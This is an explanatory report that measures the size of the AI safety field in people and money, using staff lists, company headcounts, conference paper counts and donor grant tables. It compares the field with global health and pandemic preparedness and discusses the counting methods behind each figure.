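# The size of AI safety: people, money and institutions compared with global health and pandemic preparedness

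## What is being compared, and in what units

AI safety is the effort to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence could do, especially severe harm from future, more capable systems. Global health is the effort to improve health across national borders, focusing mainly on low- and middle-income countries. Pandemic preparedness is the work that governments, laboratories and companies do before an outbreak to prevent it, detect it early and respond quickly. Researchers and funders often compare AI safety with the two health fields, usually to argue that AI safety has too few people and too little money.

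The comparison raises two questions. The first is how large the gap in people, money and institutions is when both sides are measured in the same units. The second is what that gap implies for the value of an extra dollar or researcher, and for how quickly the risks fall. Answering either question requires agreed units, because two honest people can describe the same grant or laboratory with figures that differ by a factor of three.

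### What each field covers

AI safety consists mostly of research and policy work. Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and to test whether they do. Others study, draft or campaign for rules that companies and governments might adopt. These people work in non-profits, universities, government institutes and frontier companies (those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes some of the dangers they have in mind: humanity losing control to highly intelligent systems, a small group using AI to gain lasting power over everyone else, and malicious actors using it to design new biological weapons.

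Global health work is mostly the delivery of services. The field's most cited definition, which Jeffrey Koplan and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2009, covers all study, research and practice that give priority to better and more equal health for people everywhere. The 2025 paper *An updated definition of global health* argues for revising that wording, but no budget corresponds to either version. A spending total therefore requires a narrower category, and two are commonly used.

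One measure of global health spending is total health spending, which the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, defines as all money spent on services, supplies and basic infrastructure to deliver care. IHME (2024) added up this spending for 204 countries from four sources: governments, patients paying out of pocket, private insurance and other prepaid schemes, and foreign donors. The total includes care that few people would call global health, such as a hip replacement in Munich.

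The other choice is development assistance for health, the money and goods that donors give to improve health in low- and middle-income countries. IHME counts what passes through international development agencies, and it classes UNICEF and the Gates Foundation as such agencies. This is the closer counterpart to philanthropic spending on AI safety because in both cases donors choose to support a cause, whereas most total health spending is people paying for their own care and governments paying for their citizens' care.

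Pandemic preparedness covers disease surveillance, laboratories, stockpiles and vaccine platforms, which are manufacturing methods that developers can quickly adapt to a new pathogen. It is partly like insurance, because governments pay for it even in years without an outbreak, and most of the benefit comes only if one occurs. Unlike insurance, it reduces the loss instead of compensating for it, and some of it is useful in ordinary years, since a laboratory that can identify an unknown virus can also diagnose measles. A small specialty within preparedness, catastrophic biological risk work, focuses on the worst cases, including engineered pathogens. Its purpose is more similar to that of AI safety than the purpose of any other health work is.

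The fields partly overlap, so adding their totals would count some money twice. For example, a donor's grant for a surveillance laboratory in Malawi is both development assistance for health and pandemic preparedness, and a test of whether an AI model could help a novice make a pathogen is both AI safety and catastrophic biological risk work.

Comparing dollars is also of limited use because the fields do different kinds of work. A vaccination programme needs money roughly in proportion to the number of children, and needs it again for those born the next year, but a research finding can serve every developer at little further cost. Nobody has a comparable rule for how many researchers AI safety needs, so a field with a hundredth of another's budget is not necessarily a hundredth as well funded relative to its needs.

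### Where the comparison comes from

AI risk is often compared with pandemics largely because of a one-sentence statement, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made public on 30 May 2023. Its signatories said it should be "a global priority" to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, and put that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology also signed, but leaders from Meta did not.

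The sentence sets no budget or staffing target. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble which suggests that the drafters hoped a short statement would open up discussion, because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, went further in his own remarks. He called for the same level of effort that the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war, which is a claim about resources. He also cited COVID-19 to argue that institutions for AI should exist before they are needed. He said the public had not been thinking about pandemics beforehand, though health agencies had planned for influenza pandemics long before 2020.

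None of this explains why anyone would compare AI safety with malaria control or maternal health. That comparison comes from the practice of ranking the world's problems by how much good one more person or dollar could do. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly named Open Philanthropy, created the usual framework for this, and 80,000 Hours developed it with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. The framework has three parts, which 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines in roughly these terms:

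- Scale is how much better the world would be if somebody solved the problem.
- Tractability, or "solvability" in the charity's own wording, is the share of the problem that one would expect to solve by doubling the effort.
- Neglectedness is how few resources the problem receives now.

Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor may find little of it left to fund. Neglect doesn't indicate good remaining opportunities when others have stayed away for good reason. For example, few institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, and 80,000 Hours concedes that one explanation is that many scientists think the problem is very hard.

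Benjamin Hilton applied the three parts to AI for the same charity in 2022. On scale, he guessed that there was a 10% risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. He noted that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others well above 50%. On tractability, he rated the problem "moderately tractable" but said he was highly uncertain. He could count things only for neglectedness, which is why so much of the argument about AI safety rests on numbers of people and dollars. He also noted a shortage of senior researchers to train newcomers. Such a shortage can limit a field's absorptive capacity, which is how much new money it can use well in a given time, so even a badly neglected field may have little room for a sudden large sum.

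### Narrow and wide counts

Defining a problem more narrowly makes it look more neglected. 80,000 Hours gives the example of malaria, which will seem more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an unusually promising part of it. The charity warns that a motivated person could raise or lower a problem's ranking by changing how it is defined, and recommends assessing scale and neglectedness for exactly the same problem.

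There are two main ways to count the people or money in AI safety. The narrow count includes only organisations and funds whose declared purpose is to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. The wide count adds relevant work in universities, companies and governments that is not labelled AI safety. Suppose ten computer scientists at a university study how to stop language models from obeying hostile instructions, but their group calls itself a machine learning laboratory. Only the wide count would include them.

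Qureshi reported both kinds of figure in February 2026. A count for 2025 limited to organisations that call their work AI safety was 1,100 people, and her own broader estimate was "a few thousand". For a sense of proportion, she mentioned that the World Health Organization employs over 8,000. This is reasonable as an illustration, but the units do not match. Her AI figures cover a whole field, while the 8,000 are the staff of one agency, and most people in global health work elsewhere. Treating the comparison as a measurement would make the gap look far too small. Comparing the narrow count with every nurse and doctor in the world would be the opposite mistake.

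Even a narrow count requires judgement. Hilton's 2022 estimate of about 300 people excluded anyone still training for the field. It also excluded Hilton himself, because he did not consider writing about AI risk to be direct work on it. He was unsure whether to count the operations staff of AI organisations. His 90% range was 100 to 1,500.

There is still a reasonable case for counting narrowly. 80,000 Hours usually counts only "direct effort", the work of groups consciously focused on a problem, because indirect effort is hard to measure and even harder to weight by usefulness. Most progress against ageing, for instance, has probably come from general biomedical research. 80,000 Hours corrects for this omission when it scores tractability, since doubling direct effort solves less of a problem when most of the useful work is indirect. Writers who use the small count for AI safety without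 this correction overstate what an extra researcher would add.

### Counting people

A headcount is the number of people who do any of the work. A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one person's full working time for a year. If a laboratory has a professor who gives one day a week to AI safety, an engineer who gives half her time, and two doctoral students who work on it full time, its headcount is four and its FTE figure is 2.7 (0.2 + 0.5 + 2).

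National statistical offices count research staff by the rules in the *Frascati Manual 2015*, a handbook from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets many statistical standards. The manual calls for both a headcount and a count in full-time equivalents (FTE). Counting only people whose main job is research would miss a professor who mainly teaches, and counting everyone who does any research would count her the same as a student who does research full-time. FTE is the main statistic for comparing countries.

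The manual also has rules for cases that make AI safety staff hard to count. No one can count as more than one FTE in a year, however many employers list them. Statisticians should check whether anyone below 0.1 FTE, about 20 working days, contributes enough to include. Doctoral students count if they receive pay or a grant for the research. Accountants count as support staff if they work for one research team, but not if they work in the central accounts department.

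Official research statistics are also based on surveys. The UNESCO Institute for Statistics' *Indicator 9.5.2* (2023) uses yearly questionnaires sent to around 125 countries and data that partner organisations collect from about 65 more. AI safety has no such survey, so individuals estimate its size from websites and public lists, and often have to guess what share of an organisation's staff works on it.

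People and money are two measures of the same effort, since much of the money pays salaries, so it makes no sense to add them. The 80,000 Hours neglectedness scale gives 1,000 full-time staff the same score as $100 million a year, which implies $100,000 per person. A field that spends more than that per person will look more crowded when measured in dollars than in people.

### Counting money

A commitment is money a funder has promised, often for several years at once. A disbursement is money the funder has paid. Suppose a foundation announces a grant of $60 million in January 2024 and pays it in three equal parts. Each row below correctly describes that same grant.

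| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New commitments | $60 million | $0 | $0 |
| Disbursements in the year | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Running total of disbursements | $20 million | $40 million | $60 million |

A $60 million grant announced in 2024 and paid in equal amounts over three years would count as $60 million in a total of grants announced that year, but as $20 million in a total of what recipients could spend that year. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes a real grant of this kind, $30 million to OpenAI paid at $10 million a year for three years.

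Aid statistics can also mix commitments (money promised) with disbursements (money paid). Under the definitions in the OECD's *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance*, a government that promises money directly to another country records the full amount at once, however long the payments will take. If it promises money to an international agency, it reports roughly one year's payments at a time. Statisticians mainly use disbursements, or a related measure that adjusts for the terms of loans, to calculate total aid, but they often use commitments to analyse aid by sector, according to the OECD's *Commitments' interpretation and reporting practice of selected DAC members* (2022). A figure for health aid may therefore count money promised, while the figure for all aid counts money paid.

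The last row of the table is a running total of all payments since some starting date, whereas a yearly flow covers only twelve months. A funder that pays $20 million a year for ten years can truthfully say it has given $200 million, but comparing that total with one year of health aid would make AI safety funding look ten times larger than it is.

Wealth is different again, because its owner may not have promised it to anyone. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) put the equity of OpenAI's non-profit foundation at roughly $130 billion. The foundation's grants for 2025 were about 0.03% of that, and they went to causes such as job training and veterans' mental health rather than to AI safety.

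Every sum also needs a year. The OECD converts older figures into constant dollars to remove the effects of inflation and exchange rates, but this doesn't correct for real changes in what donors give. Development assistance for health fell by 21% between 2024 and 2025, mainly because the United States cut its contribution by more than $9 billion, according to IHME research reported by Think Global Health (2025). Dividing health aid for 2024 by AI safety money for 2025 would therefore overstate the 2025 ratio by about 27%.

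## How many people work on AI safety

The two estimates already given of the AI safety workforce, about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at specialist organisations in 2025 and "a few thousand" people wherever they work, come from very different methods. A search for safety staff inside four large AI companies and counts of research papers help in judging them.

### Lists of organisations

The figure of 1,100 comes from two lists that one person compiled in September 2025. The first covers technical work (research on AI systems themselves) and includes 70 organisations with 645 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Excluding the few organisations that had closed by then, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, leaves 620 FTEs. The second covers policy, governance, forecasting and advocacy, and includes 45 organisations with 489 FTEs. Adding 620 and 489 gives 1,109.

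The compiler found organisations through Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He visited their websites to estimate how many people worked there. At many policy institutes only some of the staff work on AI safety, so he guessed the fraction. A large share of the resulting numbers are fives and tens, as expected from guesses.

Most of the organisations are very small. More than half of the entries on the technical list have five FTEs or fewer, and several consist of one person. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, is the largest employer, with 75 FTEs across both lists. Anthropic and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, have 40 each. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has 31.

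Some entries are wrong. Apart Research, a non-profit, appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley would have put his centre at 18 FTEs, not the 10 listed. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, against 30 on the list. The list gave 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which studies AI ethics and the humanities as well as advanced AI, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of that was relevant. He suspected a similar overcount at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute.

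Correcting all four entries would bring the total to between 1,070 and 1,100, depending on which Apart figure is right. The errors readers noticed almost cancel out, but any errors in the rest of the list might not.

Omissions are probably a bigger problem. Anthropic has no entry on the policy list, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind have 10 FTEs each. The technical list includes only one group in China, at Peking University. Yet Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences each contributed to around 500 or more AI safety articles between 2019 and 2024, according to *AI safety*, a page of publication statistics from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. That page defines AI safety very loosely, as discussed below, but at least one of the two institutions very likely has someone who belongs on the list.

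Any narrow count leaves out people who do AI safety work without the label, and more checking would not add them. The Berkeley researcher said he could vouch for such people in academia and expected to find them elsewhere too. He also pointed out that some employees of AI safety organisations do other work, but he thought the missing people outnumbered them. The compiler agreed that his count used staff at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the whole field.

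### How fast the lists have grown

The compiler fitted an exponential curve to the technical list and found growth of 21% a year in FTEs and 24% a year in organisations. At 21%, staff numbers double in just over three and a half years. His 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and his count of 620 was 28% higher. A straight line fitted the policy list well, although growth picked up around 2023.

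In 2022 he had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. The increase from 400 to about 1,100 in 2025 probably overstates the field's growth, because part of it comes from more complete lists. About 675 of the 1,109 FTEs in the 2025 lists are at organisations founded in 2022 or earlier. Some of those people arrived after 2022, but others were presumably already there, and the first count missed them or left out their employers.

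The annual growth rate has a related weakness. The published table gives one staff figure for each organisation, next to the year it started. If the growth curve uses only those figures, it counts 40 safety researchers at Anthropic in 2021, the year the company was founded. The curve would then show how quickly people set up new organisations and leave out hiring at existing ones.

One piece of evidence from outside the lists also points to rapid growth on the policy side. In 2022 the compiler found 45 researchers who gave "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work. By 2025 there were more than 300, though some of them may already have been doing the same work before they added the label to their profiles.

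### From 300 to "a few thousand"

80,000 Hours has published three estimates since 2022, but they can't be read as a trend. The first was Hilton's figure of 300. He raised this to 400 FTEs, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000, in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (January 2023). He attributed the change to a better estimate, not a notable increase in researchers. He had spent three or four hours on the first estimate and about two days on the second.

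He counted researchers, engineers and other staff who worked directly on technical safety, strategy or governance, and only the time they spent on risks that could be existential. He left out AI ethics, other work that might reduce those risks indirectly, and engineers who build AI systems that safety researchers use. As in his first estimate, he excluded people still training for the field. That exclusion matters more now than it did then, because AI safety research fellowships may train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026 alone.

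Hilton reached 400 by making three estimates from different data. The first used AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. The second adapted an estimate by Gavin Leech, which included a share of academic computer science. The third used the 2022 predecessor of the lists described above. The sums and the bottom row of the table are calculated from his figures.

| Data | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% interval) | Sum |
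|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
| 2022 list of organisations | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 419 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. It gives less weight to one unusually high number than an ordinary average does, and here it is 419 rather than 458. Hilton also assumed that the errors were roughly lognormal, which suits a count whose main risk is being wrong by some multiple. Under this assumption, the true figure is about as likely to be half the central estimate as double it.

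The figure in the second row is about twice as high as the other two, probably because it is meant to include relevant academics who don't work for a safety organisation. The close agreement between the other two figures is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because a database and a list of the same small field will share many organisations and many gaps.

Including support staff changes the count even more. Hilton used the ratio of researchers to all staff in AI Watch to estimate that another 770 FTEs worked in complementary roles, with an interval of 2 to 2,357. Adding this figure, which he rounded to 800, to his 400 would give 1,200 people for early 2023, more than the 1,100 in the 2025 lists. Those lists don't separate researchers from support staff, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 400 and 1,100 comes from who was counted.

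Hilton thought that more work on the number would be wasted, since a field of 300 and a field of 400 are both very small. That is reasonable for someone deciding which problem to work on, but less so when people use the headcount to calculate ratios, because if the headcount is off by a factor of two, every ratio will be too.

The third estimate comes from Qureshi, who said in February 2026 that a "few thousand" people focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives the same figure and adds that not all of these people focus on power-seeking AI, meaning systems that try to gain control at human expense. The figure is a judgement and has no uncertainty range.

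Hilton counted FTEs, whereas Qureshi counted people, which gives part-timers full weight. Qureshi also covers a broader subject, including the misuse of AI and the welfare of AI systems as well as loss of control, and her count is a wide one. 80,000 Hours compares its figure of 300 for 2022 with the 1,100 for 2025 and concludes that the field has clearly grown a lot. It surely has, but dividing Qureshi's "a few thousand" by 300 gives tenfold growth in four years, which partly reflects the change of definition.

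### Safety staff at the companies

Safety staff at the frontier companies are hard to count because the companies don't publish the number. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a column for Bloomberg, Olson (2026) argued that the companies put very little into safety roles compared with what they spend on making their systems more powerful. Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, puts the number of people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI at 373, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

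Olson had first asked the companies for their own figures. When they declined, she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for staff doing safety-related work. To keep the search broad, Glass.ai included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounty programmes, which pay people for finding flaws.

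Glass.ai's total of 373 is much higher than the 2025 lists suggest. Those lists had 105 FTEs across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they omitted xAI. They included 40 FTEs at Anthropic, where Glass.ai found 119, and 25 at OpenAI (15 technical and 10 in governance). Six months of hiring can explain only part of the difference. The rest probably comes from Glass.ai's broader definition of safety work, which included security and efforts to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health. Both are safety work in the ordinary sense, but they do not necessarily reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

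Replacing the 105 with Glass.ai's 373 would raise the 2025 total from 1,109 to about 1,380. Even an error this large in the company figures would therefore change the narrow count by only about a quarter.

The 3.4% figure is less reliable than the count of 373. People who take part in bug bounties are often outsiders, so the safety count may include some who are not among the 11,000 employees, which would make the percentage too high. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said the estimates were too low, and xAI did not reply. Anthropic told Olson that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that a figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its staff work mainly on making advanced AI less dangerous.

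Companies have an obvious interest in a high number, but none of the three offered one. Still, Anthropic's objection has some merit. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is also working on a product, so whether she counts as safety staff depends on labelling. A search of job titles can't resolve that, and an internal count might not either.

Olson also noted that a core team of about a dozen, in a company of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding work behind Demis Hassabis's Nobel Prize. Her point was that technology companies get a lot of publicity from small humanitarian projects. The example is also a reason not to read too much into headcounts, because that small team solved one of the best-known problems in biology.

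LinkedIn said in October 2026 that demand for AI safety hires had risen by 91% in a year, according to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. LinkedIn's category includes technical research, policy and building safeguards into products. The rise suggests that any count from 2025 is now too low, but it does not show that staff numbers also nearly doubled, since some posts stay empty and others replace people who left.

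### Counting papers instead of people

Published papers can identify AI safety researchers whom staff lists miss, because they record a researcher's work regardless of how her employer describes itself. In 2026 a team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model classified each paper from its title and abstract. Papers counted as AI safety if they were about risks from the most advanced systems or systems that pursue the wrong goals. Work on fairness, truthfulness and explaining ordinary models went into other categories.

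By this test, 2,328 papers were about AI safety. The number rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of all accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even though that year's NeurIPS had not yet taken place. The largest topic was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, with 657 papers.

The team then looked for connections to known safety organisations and funders by using software to search each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a fixed list. A language model checked every match. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a connection, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers in 2026 whose text the team could retrieve. The organisations and funders supported far more papers in 2026 than in 2019, but researchers with no visible tie to them accounted for most of the growth.

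Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers at these conferences rose from 48 to 744, while the estimate of technical staff at safety organisations only doubled. This is the best available evidence that the narrow count misses many people, and more each year.

If 620 technical FTEs account for 16% of the papers, the same ratio would imply about 3,900 FTEs for all of them, which fits "a few thousand" but is probably too high. The search missed some connections, particularly names deep in the acknowledgements, so the true share is above 16%. Safety organisations also publish much of their work as reports, preprints and blog posts. For instance, the classifier found only nine conference papers on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, although some organisations specialise in it. And a doctoral student may write one safety paper and then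 move on, while someone at a safety organisation works on little else.

Some of the growth in papers may also come from changes in vocabulary. The category for alignment training has 457 papers, and companies have commercial as well as safety reasons to want models that follow instructions. A classifier based only on abstracts can't determine why researchers did the work. This may not matter for a count of useful research, but it does matter for an estimate of how many people are trying to prevent a disaster.

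The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts AI safety research far more broadly. It had to write its own definition because the field had no leading journal and no single category in the main research archives. Its first count, *The state of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The latest edition, which covers 2019 to 2024, credits the United States with 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide.

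The conference count, by comparison, was only 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023. Three conferences are a small part of the world's research, but most of the gap must come from ETO's definition of safety, which ETO calls very broad. Its clusters of safety research included algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples that a model learns from. The ten companies with the most articles in the ETO statistics include Robert Bosch, a maker of car parts and household appliances, with 93 articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

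These counts also shift with the method. Authors at American organisations had a 30% share in the edition for 2018 to 2023 and a 21% share in the edition for 2019 to 2024. The two periods have five years in common, so the American share can't really have fallen that far. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations and a new classification of research fields, which probably explain most of the drop. Comparing one edition with the next is therefore an unreliable way to measure growth.

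### Which figure fits which question

The table lists the estimates by date. The last two rows are counts of papers, and there is no reliable way to convert these into numbers of people.

| Year | What the figure covers | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Direct work on existential risk from AI | 300 FTEs | Hilton, first estimate |
| Early 2023 | The same, with better data | 400 FTEs (200–1,000) | Hilton |
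| Early 2023 | The same, plus complementary roles | About 1,200 FTEs | Hilton, added together |
| 2025 | Staff of listed AI safety organisations | About 1,100 FTEs | Two lists of organisations |
| Early 2026 | Safety staff at four AI companies, broadly defined | 373 people | Mint |
| Early 2026 | People focused on the most important AI risks, anywhere | A few thousand people | Qureshi |
| 2019–2024 | Articles on AI safety, very broadly defined | About 56,000 articles | ETO, from the US share |
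| 2026 | Safety papers at two machine learning conferences | 999 papers | Conference classification |

The narrow count, roughly 1,100 to 1,400 people in 2025, is the relevant one for a donor who wants to know how many people already work at the sort of organisation she might fund. The upper end uses the Glass.ai figure for company staff. If technical staff kept growing at 21% a year, their number would rise from 620 in September 2025 to about 750 a year later, though this estimate extrapolates from a curve with the faults described above.

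"A few thousand" is the better estimate of how many people are trying to reduce severe risks from AI, wherever they work. The conference papers make it more believable because they show that much of the research happens outside the listed organisations. The estimate is still rough, and both 2,000 and 5,000 are plausible.

Measuring growth over time requires a single method with a fixed definition. The conference classification comes closest, since the same model applied the same rules to every year. But it measures research output at three venues and captures very little policy work, with just 26 of its 2,328 safety papers on policy and governance. For judging how seriously the companies take safety, the only published figure of its kind is that 3.4% of their staff work on it, and nobody outside the companies can say whether the true share is closer to 2% or 10%.

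## How much money goes to AI safety

Outside government, most of the money for AI safety comes from a few wealthy donors and from the AI companies. The main donors gave roughly $570 million in 2025 and may commit between $1.5 billion and $1.9 billion in 2026. The companies probably spend a few hundred million dollars a year on their own safety staff. These totals rely on many guesses. Giving has also grown so quickly since 2024 that using the wrong year, or confusing money committed with money paid out, can change a total by a factor of two or more.

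### From 2014 to 2024

Spending on AI safety was $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which very loosely forecast $10.5 million for 2017. In 2014 almost all the work took place at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme.

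This count included only organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. It was meant to record money in the year when the work happened. For example, it treated a batch of research grants awarded in 2015 as if recipients spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. The figures are therefore closer to disbursements than to commitments.

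The estimate counted each company researcher at $300,000, including overheads and computing. AI Impacts warned that, under this method, a researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI would become roughly ten times as expensive without necessarily producing ten times as much. Several researchers made such moves in 2016, so some of that year's growth in spending came from higher pay for the same people.

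By 2023, three funds alone were giving about $80 million a year. According to a tally of grant databases last updated in January 2025, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave about $46 million of this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave about $4 million. The tally leaves out Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid counting them twice, but it does not spread multi-year grants over the years they covered. The total for 2021 therefore looks unusually high because it includes an $11 million grant to a Berkeley research centre that was meant to last five years.

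The tally leaves out smaller funds, academic grants, most individual donors and the companies' own spending. The compiler separately estimated about $32 million for companies, $11 million for universities and $2 million for individuals in 2023, which would bring that year's total to about $125 million. The university figure is the least reliable. Most of it comes from one American government programme, to which Open Philanthropy also contributed, and the compiler thought the figure could be as high as $64 million if it included researchers with no link to the safety community.

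The tally also omits a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy and grant-making non-profit, received in 2021. Including it would have made 2021 look like the field's best-funded year by a wide margin. Leaving it out was reasonable, because the gift added to the institute's assets and did not pay for $665 million of work that year. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's donors published by the charitable funding platform Manifund, puts the institute's 2025 grants at $7.08 million. The institute also spends money on its own programmes.

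### Coefficient Giving's commitments

The largest donor has since multiplied its giving about sixfold. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the grant-maker committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organisations). It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

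In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026), Alexander Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because helping to start new organisations takes a lot of staff time before they can absorb much money. That forecast was out of date within six months, which is a reason to treat any projection for 2027 with caution.

Berger's letter also has separate figures for technical safety research, where giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. That $46 million is easy to confuse with the tally's $46 million for 2023, which covers all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. Comparing the tally's figure with the $168 million for 2024 would suggest that giving nearly quadrupled in a year, but part of the increase could come from a wider category.

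These figures are all commitments or total grants, and the larger grants often last several years. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to cause harm, will receive more than $70 million over two years, or at least $35 million a year. Epoch AI, which collects data on the progress of AI, will receive $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. Together the two grants add $138 million to the commitments for 2026 but pay for about $58 million of work a year.

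If Coefficient Giving paid every grant in two equal yearly parts, starting in the year of the commitment, it would disburse roughly $680 million in 2026, which is half of the $351 million committed in 2025 plus half of the $1 billion committed in 2026. With three equal parts, the total would be about $510 million, including a third of the 2024 commitments. Many grants are shorter than this and some are longer, but recipients will probably have well under $1 billion to spend in 2026.

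### Adding up the donors

Manifund's bulletin lists thirteen funders, with an amount for 2025 and an expected amount for 2026. It gives no total, but its rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The table shows the 1 November 2026 version.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own announcement |
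| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A guess from partial announcements |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target in hiring materials, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A stated maximum for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | A plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Grants recommended in its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of its first round |
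| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | An estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants to date, extended to the full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | 10 | €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Grants to date, extended to the full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | An estimate |
| Sum | 566 | 1,852 | |

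Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Manifund puts its 2025 grants at $409 million (about $400 million in an earlier edition), which is higher than the $351 million Coefficient Giving reports because Manifund used a different source. The $409 million is the sum of two funds in Coefficient Giving's public grants database. One supports work on advanced AI and made 189 grants worth $324.3 million. The other, the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, made 43 grants worth $85.0 million and, as its name suggests, is not limited to AI. Counting all of it probably makes the total too high.

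The database also omits some grants, which has the opposite effect of making its totals too low. It does not contain the grant to Redwood Research, or a grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Existing entries also change. Over two weeks in September 2026, the second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff moved grants to other dates or categories. The database lists only $287 million from the two funds for 2026 so far, so a researcher who relied on it would conclude that Coefficient Giving's AI grants had fallen in 2026, when they had nearly tripled.

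Some money appears in more than one row. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons, a new system in which part-time evaluators advise several donors. Removing all of BlueDot's grants and the other two flows would lower the 2026 sum by about $16 million, or less than 1%. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who with his wife, Cari Tuna, provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, also gave $29 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $5 million through Lightcone Commons. If Coefficient Giving includes those gifts in its total, the overlap rises to about $50 million, which is still under 3% of the sum.

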